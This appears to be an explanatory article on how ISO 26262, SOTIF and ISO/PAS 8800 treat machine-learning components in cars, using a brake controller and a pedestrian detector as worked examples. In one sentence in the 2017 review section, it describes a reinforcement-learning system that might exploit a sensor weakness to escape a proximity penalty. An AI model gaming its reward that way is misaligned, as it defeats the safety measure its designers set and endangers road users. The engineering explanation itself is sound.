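# Automotive AI safety standards (ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800) as precedents for machine-learning standards

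## How road-vehicle safety standards work

Road-vehicle safety standards set out what engineers from many companies and countries have agreed on to keep a car's electronics and software from injuring people. Three of them apply to cars that use machine learning. ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as built but are still not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in vehicles.

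The sequence of standards interests people outside the car industry because carmakers had a mature safety standard before trained models arrived, and then had to extend it. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, a talk to a European Space Agency conference, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) proposed ISO/PAS 8800, the newest of the three documents, as an interim measure for other industries. General-purpose AI, meaning models that serve many tasks and that other people adapt, differs more from a brake controller than a spacecraft does. Whether the approach can extend to general-purpose AI depends on its components, most of which were developed before the AI they now have to cover.

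### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, and its technical committees draft its standards. Subcommittee SC 32 (electrical and electronic components and general system aspects) of committee TC 22 (road vehicles) drafted all three documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) explains in its introduction that ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a functional-safety series from the International Electrotechnical Commission, to cars. The first edition, which includes ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011), applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, of December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

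To become a full International Standard, a document first needs a technical committee's consensus on a committee draft, according to ISO (2026). National bodies then vote on a draft standard and again on a final draft, and each vote needs approval from at least 75% of the members voting. The next edition of ISO 26262 gives an idea of how long this takes. Work on its Part 7 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, and the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

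A publicly available specification (PAS) is faster to produce than a full standard, and ISO reserves it for urgent market needs. It requires consensus only within a working group or an outside organisation. A PAS can last at most six years, after which ISO turns it into a full standard or withdraws it. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), reaches that limit in December 2030. It is publicly available but not free, and a copy costs 227 Swiss francs.

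Compliance with these documents is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes ISO 26262 as a voluntary industry standard.

### Harm, hazard and unreasonable risk

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out the definitions that ISO 26262 is built on. Harm is physical injury or damage to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and it must come from malfunctioning behaviour, such as brakes that apply themselves. A hazardous event is a hazard in a particular driving situation, such as brakes applying themselves in front of a lorry. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context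 according to valid societal moral concepts".

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 excludes property damage, including damage to the car itself, from its definition of risk. ISO 21448 uses the same definition, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). A fault that could only damage the car or cause its owner financial loss is therefore not a hazard under either standard.

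The definition depends on the word "unreasonable" but does not quantify it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) argues that an absolute standard would be unworkable. Automated vehicles operate in an open world, where developers can reduce risk but never remove it, so a rule that required zero risk would leave developers in legal uncertainty or keep the technology off the road. The risk that remains after all the safety measures is called residual risk. According to Becker and colleagues, a company mitigates unreasonable risk by fulfilling the recommendations of ISO 26262, and the residual risk is then acceptable "by industry standards". Engineers therefore judge whether the risk is acceptable, even though the definition refers to society's morals.

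### Rating one hazard by hand

They make it in a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. The brake study is a useful example because its appendices and tables show the intermediate steps, which companies usually keep private. The system was an ordinary hydraulic brake with antilock, traction and stability control.

The analysts began with a list of 23 functions. They applied seven guidewords to each, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "not requested", and identified 171 possible malfunctions, of which 159 could lead to a hazard. They also used a second method, which examines each command the controller can issue. Together, the two methods yielded nine vehicle-level hazards. The analysts then combined these hazards with 201 driving situations and rated the combinations.

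Take one of the nine, unintended deceleration. A car is doing 120 km/h on a busy motorway when its brake computer commands full pressure at all four wheels, although neither the driver nor any other system in the car has requested braking. The driver behind runs into it. ISO 26262 rates such an event on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
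| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

A collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs. Becker and colleagues give E4 to a situation that can take up more than a tenth of driving time, as motorway traffic does for many drivers. Controllability covers everyone involved, including people outside the car. It is rated C3 here because the driver in front cannot release brakes that a computer is holding on, and the driver behind has very little time to react.

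The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A, the least strict, to D. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D. Becker and colleagues also assigned ASIL D to unintended deceleration.

Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the official lookup table in all 36 cells: a sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, which means that the company's ordinary quality processes suffice. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) notes that QM is not an ASIL. Half of the cells are QM, and one is D. The sum is only a memory aid. The classes are ordered categories, so a sum of 10 does not mean 25% more risk than a sum of 8.

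Severity alone does not determine the level. In another case from the brake study, the driver swerves and brakes hard at high speed, and a malfunction stops the stability control from helping. The crash could kill (S3) and the driver could do little to avoid it (C3), but such manoeuvres are uncommon (E2), so the sum is 8 and the level is B. When a hazard gets different levels in different situations, ISO 26262 requires the strictest one.

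The ratings also depend on the analyst. For unintended propulsion in the same stretch of fast, heavy traffic, one analyst rated controllability C2 and another rated it C3, and they never reached consensus. A one-point difference on any of the scales moves the result by a whole letter, so a disagreement of this size changes how much work the engineers must do.

Long tables of methods in the standard determine how much work is required. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces one on handling software errors. At ASIL C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, where a failing system falls back to a reduced service. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in effect a second channel that does the same job separately.

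### The V-model and the assurance argument

Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, here "prevent unintended vehicle deceleration", and give it the hazard's ASIL. They then follow the V-model, a V-shaped diagram of product development. On the left side, they refine the goal into requirements for the brake system, then for its control module, then for the software, and finally a programmer writes small units of code. Every requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal it comes from. On the right side, they test each unit against its own design, the assembled software against the software requirements, and finally the vehicle against the safety goal.

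In the brake study, the analysts derived 198 functional safety requirements from eight safety goals. They also sketched eleven test scenarios in which engineers could inject simulated faults while the car is driving, to see whether the safety goal still holds. The V is valuable because it lets an assessor trace any line of code up to the hazard it helps to prevent. This works only if someone wrote down at each level what the part should do, and a trained neural network does not meet that condition.

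Tests and analyses pile up, and somebody has to explain why they add up to an acceptably safe car. The explanation is the assurance argument, also known as a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. A tiny one for the brake could run:

- Claim: no single fault in the brake computer can cause full braking that nobody requested.
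- Argument: a second processor compares every brake command with the pedal position and with requests from other systems, and releases the pressure if they disagree.
- Evidence: test reports in which engineers injected faults into the first processor and the second released the brakes in time.

Joyce and colleagues build arguments from the same pieces but also ask what doubts remain, which improves most arguments. Here, the two processors might share a power supply, so one electrical fault could disable both. The engineers would have to change the design or add evidence that this cannot happen. A real argument has hundreds of such steps, and ISO/PAS 8800 relies more on project-specific arguments of this kind than on fixed rules.

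### A pedestrian detector

A car may also contain a trained component, such as a pedestrian detector that reports whether there is a person in a picture from the front camera. No programmer writes rules for what a person looks like. Instead, in supervised learning, people label many pictures "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculations, and the adjusted numbers are called its weights.

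Suppose the developers have 100,000 labelled pictures. They train the detector on 80,000, the training set, and hold back the other 20,000 as a test set, because a model can do well on pictures it was trained on by relying on their accidental details. Half of the test pictures show a pedestrian. The detector misses the pedestrian in 200 of those 10,000 pictures and raises a false alarm on 100 of the 10,000 without one. That makes 300 mistakes in 20,000 pictures, an error rate of 1.5%.

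The single figure combines two errors with very different dangers. If the system misses a person, the car does not brake for them. A false alarm may make a car with automatic emergency braking stop hard on the motorway for no reason. This is the same event that was rated ASIL D above, but here it happens without any hardware fault.

Salay and colleagues caution that an error rate is a statistical estimate that may differ from the rate on the road, and that the cases that matter most for safety are often rare in the data. If 20 of 20,000 test pictures show a person in a wheelchair and the detector misses all 20, the error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, which a developer who looked only at the total would hardly notice.

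### Where the system drives, and who is watching

The danger of a missed detection depends on where the car is and whether a person is ready to brake. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International developed with ISO, provides the common vocabulary for both but sets no safety requirements.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather, speeds and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a feature designed to work only on motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings. SAE's taxonomy sorts features into levels from 0 to 5 according to what the human has to do while the feature is on, and levels 2 to 4 matter most here.

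- At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, and the driver supervises it the whole time.
- At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its ODD. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take over promptly on request, for instance when the lane markings have been unreadable for too long.
- At Level 4 the system also deals with its own emergencies, for instance by parking at the roadside, and the people inside are passengers. SAE's example is a driverless vehicle at low speed in designated urban centres.

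Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it intervenes only momentarily and the driver keeps driving. The same pedestrian detector could serve in an ordinary car with emergency braking and in a driverless shuttle, but the HARA would differ. An attentive driver may respond to a pedestrian the detector misses, while a shuttle passenger probably cannot, which pushes the shuttle's controllability rating towards C3. A narrow ODD can instead lower the exposure rating, since a feature confined to motorways rarely encounters pedestrians.

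### The three documents side by side

The detector also shows which failures each document covers. ISO 26262 applies when a memory fault corrupts the detector's weights, and SOTIF applies when the detector has no fault but misses a man in low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explicitly excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds of failure when they arise in an AI component. ISO has marked all three documents for revision. The questions in the last column follow Joyce and colleagues.

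| Document | Date | Cause of hazard covered | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | November 2011; second edition December 2018 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Does the system correctly do what its specification requires? |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | 2019; full standard June 2022 | Gaps in the specification and limits of performance, without a fault | Is the specified function safe enough, and does the system make up for the weaknesses of its parts? |
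| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components | Can people trust the decisions of the AI system? |

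## 2011 to 2018: why ISO 26262 did not fit trained neural networks

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, and its drafters had in mind software that people program. Engineers who compared it with trained networks found some requirements that network developers could not meet and others that made no sense for a trained network.

### What Part 6 expects of a program

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reduce Part 6 to one principle: if developers work with enough rigour, the risk left over from software failures becomes acceptable. Under this principle nobody has to measure how often the finished program fails. The ASIL determines how much rigour is enough. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in the 2011 edition, each with a grade for each ASIL: ++ for highly recommended, + for recommended and o for no recommendation either way. The table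 for handling errors in the software architecture reads:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a calculation | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Such methods work best on a program whose safety-related behavior is completely specified. For example, the safety goal "prevent unintended vehicle deceleration" might lead to a software requirement that the commanded brake pressure is zero whenever the pedal is up and no other system requests braking. A programmer writes a short function for this, a colleague reviews it, and a tester runs it with those inputs and checks that the output is zero. The tester tries only a few cases, but the requirement applies at every speed, on every road and in all weather.

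Each level of the V-model is the specification for the level below. Reviewers check that the lower level does everything the upper one requires and adds no other behaviour. They can do this only if the parts are small and readable, which is why Part 6 has rules for source code. A function should have one entry and one exit and should not call itself, and each variable name should refer to only one thing.

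### A function that nobody can fully specify

In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and four other engineers from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that driver assistance breaks this chain. Their argument starts from the model, or simplified picture of the world, that engineers need to turn a safety goal into a technical requirement.

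An airbag, for example, must open in an accident, and engineers commonly define "accident" as an acceleration above some threshold. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a pothole caused an acceleration above that threshold. The airbag went off and the car crashed, although the software had done what its specification required. The definition was too simple, but it existed before anyone built the airbag, so engineers could study where it might fail.

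Object recognition has no such model in advance. Engineers have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of labelled video, and tune the parameters of a general-purpose function until its outputs fit the samples. They can easily choose the wrong kind of function. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of a straight line that fits a handful of points well enough, although the points come from a sine curve, which no straight line can follow for long.

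Trained neural networks leave a gap in the V-model. The safety goals concern cars and people, while the software requirements describe a learning algorithm that could serve almost any purpose. Only the training samples connect the two. Testers could examine every untrained neuron, as the usual code coverage rules require, and confirm that each one works correctly without learning whether the trained network brakes for the right objects.

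Salay and colleagues later asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki tried to write one. Their first rule was that something upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a person whose head is hidden behind a sign. A program that works on pixels would also need definitions of "leg" and "torso", and nobody can fully define those either. Practically every pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, but so are dogs and dustbins. There is some psychological evidence that people learn such categories partly from examples. If so, training may be the only practical way to build a pedestrian detector, and a standard that required complete specifications would rule it out.

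Spanfelner and colleagues did not think better sensors could close the gap. A radar that cannot measure height may register a drink can or a gully cover as a car, and a different sensor might solve that. But the dummy cars manufacturers use in tests are built to look like real cars to the sensor, even though hitting one hurts nobody. However well engineers tune the system, detecting more real obstacles means raising more false alarms.

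In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) saw significant challenges in certifying autonomy algorithms. They thought it more feasible to design the rest of the system so that existing software safety methods would be enough. In their monitor/actuator pair, a complex function determines what the car should do and a much simpler one checks it. In a version that Salay and Czarnecki describe, engineers develop the monitor to a high ASIL, and when it detects an error, it switches off the complex function and brings the system to a safe state. Koopman and Wagner also proposed deliberately injecting faults to test rare cases more efficiently.

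The pair helps only to the extent that someone can specify what the monitor should check. A programmed monitor with its own distance sensor can detect that the planned path runs into something solid, but if it relies on the same camera and detector as the system it monitors, it cannot identify cases where the detector has missed a person.

### The 2017 review of the whole standard

Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, went through all ten parts of the 2011 edition. They began with four properties of machine learning that matter for safety:

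- **Non-transparency.** A network stores what it has learned in a form that people can hardly read, so an assessor cannot gain confidence by inspecting it.
- **Error rate.** A trained model is seldom fully correct, even on test data, and engineers must assume that it will fail from time to time.
- **Training-based behaviour.** The training set contains only some of the possible inputs, and may not represent the rest.
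- **Instability.** Training again, even on the same data, can produce a very different network, so engineers may be unable to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

"An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" (2017) identified five areas where the standard needed to treat a trained component differently from a programmed one. One was in Part 3, which covers hazard analysis, and the other four were in Part 6, which covers software development.

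ISO 26262's hazard analysis starts from malfunctions, but a driver who trusts automated steering too much may stop watching the road, and over time may lose the skill to take over, even if nothing in the car malfunctions. Salay and colleagues recommended widening the definition of hazard to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact. They saw less need for change with reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such a program might learn to avoid the penalty for getting too close to other cars by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close they are. That hazard is new, but it comes from a fault in the reward, and ISO 26262 already covers faults.

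They observed that faults such as a bad training set or an unsuitable network layout are peculiar to machine learning, but lead to a wrong output for some input, as faults in any other software do. They therefore proposed no change to the failure analysis and recommended that the standard require fault-finding tools made for machine learning, such as one that traces wrong classifications back to bad training data. This somewhat understates the problem. Spanfelner and colleagues had pointed out that a program that handles all its samples correctly is basically correct from the software designer's point of view, and only someone who starts from the safety goal can call the choice of samples an error.

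The third recommendation concerns training sets, which are inherently incomplete and so cannot replace a specification. Salay and colleagues wanted the rules to depend on the function. If a function can be fully specified, the standard could require conventional programming. For perception, it should accept a partial specification, for example that nothing taller than 9 feet is a pedestrian, along with requirements for the training set and measures of how well it covers the possible inputs. They doubted that more data alone would ever make the error rate low enough at a high ASIL. Developers should therefore add protection around the model, such as two pedestrian detectors with different designs and training sets, whose disagreement signals a possible error.

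Salay and colleagues also advised against end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate components for finding the lane or planning the path. Even if researchers identify parts of it with distinct functions, retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. An end-to-end network can also need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. Because ISO 26262 presupposes a stable hierarchy of components, Salay and colleagues recommended allowing machine learning only inside individual components.

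The last area was software techniques. The review counted 75, and sorted the 34 that apply to single units of code by whether a developer could use them on a trained model. (The 2018 report counts 83, and the difference of eight equals the number of coding guidelines it lists.) Black-box tests work without change. So does fault injection, since an engineer can break connections in a network or alter its weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, would need adapting because they cannot read the network. About 40% of the 34 techniques, roughly fourteen, cannot be used, including the rule against using one variable name twice, which has no counterpart in a network. Many of the highly recommended techniques carry over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

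Salay and colleagues concluded that the standard should state what a technique is for. For example, instead of the rule on variable names, it could require any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, objected that Salay's review does not cover how effective the techniques are against the new kinds of failure. The objection is fair, because a developer can inject faults into a network without learning whether it recognizes people in wheelchairs.

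### Rewriting Part 6 line by line

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki examined what each requirement of Part 6 would mean for a trained component and adapted it where they could. They first calculated how much the two main obstacles, the lack of a specification and the lack of readability, limit the use of Part 6's methods. They gave each method a weight *R* of 1 if it is recommended and 2 if it is highly recommended, and set *C* to 1 if the method still works under a given condition and 0 if it does not. The score for one ASIL is ΣCR / ΣR, the share of the total weight that belongs to methods that still work, and they averaged it over the four ASILs.

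| Condition | Verification (reviews and analysis) | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Readable program, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable program | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has no complete specification and people cannot read its contents, so it can score at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

The adapted Part 6 begins with a decision: developers may use machine learning only if programming will not do. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" passes, because nobody can specify it completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" does not, since programmers can manage that with radar or laser sensors and signal processing. If the car only needs to avoid whatever is in front of it, the obstacle requirement is also the safer choice, as it includes all the pedestrians. The main changes after that are these:

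| Subject in Part 6 | What Salay and Czarnecki did with it |
|---|---|
| Software safety requirements | Replaced the full specification with the strongest possible partial one, plus requirements for the data |
| Verification of the requirements | Added a check that they cover the possible inputs adequately |
| Error detection and handling | Kept it, with different models and training sets for redundancy |
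| Design rules for source code | Found them inapplicable, with no accepted replacement |
| Unit tests | Kept most, and added an analysis of why each test passed or failed |
| Coverage of the code by tests | Kept the aim, with substitutes such as the coverage of neurons |

A partial specification can rule out implausibly tall pedestrians. It can also require that the detector's answer stay the same when a person is moved one pixel to the right or snow is added to the picture. Developers can use such a rule to generate extra training pictures, check the finished model, and monitor its outputs on the road. Salay and Czarnecki also describe a fallback for when the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence. A simple programmed rule then treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The car will sometimes be cautious around objects such as dustbins, which is acceptable.

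Salay and Czarnecki included the analysis of test results because a model can pass for the wrong reason. If the test pictures with pedestrians happen to be darker than the others, a network may learn to recognise darkness. They therefore required developers to show that every feature the model uses is causally connected to the answer. Doing so for a large network was an open research problem in 2018, and they acknowledged that many of their other requirements also depended on unfinished research. Radlak and colleagues thought that starting at Part 6 was too late. In their scheme, the work on machine learning starts in the concept phase, when engineers define the whole system and its surroundings, and continues after the car is on sale.

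### One failure in 100 million hours

Part 6 requires unit tests to show that software meets its specification. Salay and Czarnecki infer that every failure on the test set is serious, at any ASIL, and needs careful assessment. Trained models, however, usually fail some of their tests. ISO 26262 does accept a small failure rate for hardware, because electronic parts inevitably fail over time, whereas a programmer can correct a software error once a test reveals it.

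Texas Instruments (2020) gives the hardware failure limits in FIT, which Microchip defines as failures per billion hours of operation. The limit is 10 FIT (one failure per 100 million hours) at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. The second edition of ISO 26262 expresses the measure as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018).

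The ASIL D figure cannot be meaningfully compared with a detector's error rate. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 1% of the frames that show one would miss 1,080 frames an hour at 30 frames a second with somebody always in view, which is about 100 billion times the ASIL D figure. But the ASIL D figure limits violations of a safety goal, per hour of operation, from random hardware faults. The detector's 1% counts wrong outputs from a single component, per frame, and most of them endanger nobody, for example because the person is on the pavement or the car is standing still. Even when someone is in the way, a car at 50 km/h travels less than half a metre between two frames, and the next frame may show the person clearly.

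The danger of a 1% miss rate depends on how the misses are distributed. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the probability of ten in a row, which is a third of a second, would be 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so the low sun or dark coat that hides a person in one frame will probably hide them in the next. In the extreme case, the detector sees 99 pedestrians in every frame and never sees the hundredth. Its error rate is still 1% if all of them are in view equally long, but it is far more dangerous than a detector that misses each pedestrian only in occasional, isolated frames.

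To compare the two numbers, engineers would have to convert the detector's errors into violations of a safety goal per hour. Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in 2012 for false alarms that trigger emergency braking. Developers would list the conditions that confuse the sensor, test combinations of them, and estimate how often an error coincides with the other conditions needed for a violation. In an invented example for missed pedestrians, a person steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours, the camera overlooks one in 1,000 of these people for too long, and the radar misses one in 100 of those. Multiplying these figures gives one violation per 100 million hours, which equals the ASIL D limit. The radar figure is the hardest to establish, because heavy rain could impair the camera and the radar together.

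ISO 26262 also contained nothing to compare the result with. It requires failure rates only for random hardware faults, for which engineers have plenty of data. Spanfelner and colleagues suggested that each developer at first set its own accepted rate for functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in performance that can lead to a hazard without any fault. They hoped carmakers and suppliers would eventually agree on a common rate.

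### What changed in the second edition

Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted the second edition to cover functional insufficiencies. The foreword to Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) lists fourteen main changes, including requirements for motorcycles, guidance for semiconductors and references to cybersecurity, but machine learning is not among them. The list mentions model-based development, but this refers to design models from which engineers can generate code. According to ISO's summary of Part 6, the scope still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so the standard does not cover how well a fault-free detector recognises people.

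Radlak and colleagues confirm that the requirements of ISO 26262 do not cover the specific properties of machine learning. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, explicitly recommends against artificial intelligence. However, Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) allows a company to depart from a requirement if its safety plan shows that the requirement does not apply, or if it has a rationale for not complying that has passed an assessment. Companies could therefore justify trained detectors method by method, and two competitors could justify similar detectors quite differently. Spanfelner and colleagues warned in 2012 that such individual solutions would not help in a liability case and would make products hard to compare.

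By 2018 ISO was already working on ISO 21448, a separate document for hazards that arise without a fault. Salay and Czarnecki noted that it addressed performance limits in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle tests, but had no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development.

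## 2016 to 2022: SOTIF, a standard for hazards without a fault

ISO published SOTIF as a publicly available specification, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 and as a full standard in June 2022. Both versions cover hazards that occur when nothing has failed, such as an emergency braking system on a motorway mistaking a road sign for a car ahead and braking hard. The camera and processor work and the program does what its developers wrote, but the driver behind may still run into the car. ISO 26262 is of little help here because it assumes that the intended function is safe (ISO 2022, introduction).

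### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The weakness behind such an event is a functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification might be the engineers' omission of an uncommon road sign, which leaves the car unable to respond to it properly. A performance insufficiency might be a sensor's short range or a classifier's low accuracy.

Neither kind has any effect until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario, in this case whatever made the sign look like a car. ISO's 2019 specification, which still used the term "triggering event", gives other examples. A rising sun can affect a camera, rain and snow a radar, and a heavy woollen coat an ultrasonic sensor. In another example, a detector correctly recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, but the software rejects the detection because of a wrong assumption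 that pedestrians do not move that fast.

The hazardous behaviour causes harm only if it occurs where it can hurt someone, such as in front of a car that is following closely, and the people involved fail to control the situation. Engineers can therefore reduce the risk at several points, not only by improving the classifier.

### The SOTIF loop

The 2019 text arranges the work as a loop. Engineers first specify the function: what it is for, when it is active, how much control it has over the car, which sensors it uses and what it expects of the driver. They also list its known performance limits and the countermeasures. On each pass, they update this specification with what they have learned.

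Next the engineers look for hazards. This step resembles the HARA of ISO 26262, but they do not assign an ASIL. They ask whether each hazardous event could credibly cause harm. If people can generally control the event or nobody would get hurt, no improvement is necessary. For the remaining hazards, they set acceptance criteria before testing, such as a maximum number of false alarms in a test drive of a certain length.

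The text gives two principles for choosing a criterion. Under the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system should not carry significantly more residual risk than comparable existing ones. GAMAB can apply to total risk, so a developer may accept more risk from one hazard in exchange for less from another. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), developers weigh the remaining risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further.

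The engineers then turn to causes. They start from the known limits of each component and look for scenarios that could expose them. They also start from roads, weather and driver behaviour to identify limits they had not thought of. A triggering condition is acceptable if it meets two criteria: the probability that the system causes a hazardous event is below the target, and no scenario is systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. The second criterion is needed because a fleet-wide average can hide some dangers. If the car brakes hard every time it crosses one particular metal bridge, the rate of hazardous events across the fleet may be tiny, but a commuter who uses that bridge meets the hazard twice a day.

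When a condition fails either test, the engineers change or restrict the function. They can add a different type of sensor, improve the algorithm, reduce the system's authority, hand control to the driver or make misuse less likely. If the afternoon sun blinds the camera, the system might continue on radar with restricted authority. If no sensor works in a snowstorm, the system alerts the driver to take over.

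Engineers then test the scenarios they already know to be hazardous (verification) and search for hazardous ones they don't yet know about (validation). For validation, SOTIF suggests long drives, fleet tests and random inputs such as flipped camera images. Its list of difficult places to drive includes Naples, Seoul at rush hour and Las Vegas at night, where there are far more lights than on a normal road. It also suggests telling test drivers that they are there to check the sound system, presumably so that they drive as they usually would. How far they need to drive is a separate statistical question.

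The release decision has three possible outcomes:

- Acceptance, if the validation strategy covered all the specified use cases, the car can reach a state without unreasonable risk when necessary, the results meet the acceptance criteria, and nobody observed behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event.
- Conditional acceptance, if testers did observe such behaviour but the developers have evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. They must show this by a specified date.
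- Rejection in all other cases, which can send the engineers back to change or restrict the function.

The 2022 standard adds a final step, monitoring in operation. The full text of this clause is available only in the paid version. The free preview shows just its headings, which include topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. The introduction also mentions monitoring SOTIF incidents in the field.

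In the 2019 text, only the objectives at the start of each clause are binding, and the methods are suggestions. A company can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them. This approach suits trained components better than the graded tables of ISO 26262, because developers don't have to explain why rules such as those about variable names don't apply to a neural network. It also leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

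### The four areas

Both versions sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people who stand against a low sun, and nobody has noticed. The scenario belongs to Area 3. When a test drive or an analysis reveals the problem, it moves to Area 2. The car is no safer, but the engineers now know what to fix. If they add radar, which does not depend on light, and verification confirms that the car now brakes in time, the scenario moves to Area 1. They could also prevent the function from operating in low sun, which limits the danger without improving the detector.

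The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough for the residual risk to be acceptable. In the 2019 text, the goal for Area 3 is for developers to reduce the unknown as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort". Area 4 appears only for completeness.

Safe scenarios can also become hazardous when the system changes. According to the text, the average distance between unintended behaviours can be expected to grow as engineers correct problems and to shrink whenever they add a feature. It therefore calls for repeating the tests for known hazardous triggering events on every release, unless there is a good reason to test less.

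### The manhole cover and the drinks can

The 2019 text applies the whole loop to an automatic emergency brake. A radar measures the distance to whatever is in front, and the system brakes when a collision seems imminent. The hazard is that the car makes an emergency stop for no reason in heavy suburban traffic and is hit from behind. Its driver cannot prevent that collision, and the driver behind can do so only if the gap between the cars is large enough.

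The triggering conditions include manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans, all of which can return an echo that the system mistakes for an obstacle. Spanfelner and colleagues had used nearly the same objects in 2012 to show the limits of ISO 26262. The engineers in the example reduce the damage from a false alarm by limiting how long or how hard the system may brake, not by trying to make the radar tell a can from a car.

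The engineers then test the known triggers on a track, in simulation or on a long drive, and repeat these tests in each new project. Only one known hazardous scenario remains, in which the system still reacts to a moving can. The engineers assume that a can very rarely moves in front of a car, so they accept the risk and leave the scenario in Area 2 as a known hazard. They release the system after a further long drive to look for unknown scenarios.

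The braking limit is part of the intended function, so SOTIF covers whether the limit is low enough, while ISO 26262 covers any fault that stops it from working.

The trade-off that Spanfelner and colleagues described, between false alarms and missed obstacles, is easier to see in another annex, which models the decision to brake with three conditions that must all hold:

- *P*<sub>E</sub>, the probability that there is an object ahead, is above a threshold.
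- *P*<sub>C</sub>, the probability of colliding with it, is above a threshold.
- TTC, the time left before the collision, is below a threshold.

If engineers raise the threshold for *P*<sub>E</sub>, the car brakes for fewer cans, but it may also brake too late for a real obstacle that the radar detects poorly. If they limit the braking force, the car hits real obstacles at a higher speed.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption about the moving can, which the text doesn't support with a figure or any other evidence. Most readers would probably accept it for cans, but the same assumption about people who cross the road away from a crossing would be wrong in most cities. In 2018 a test car struck and killed a person who was crossing this way.

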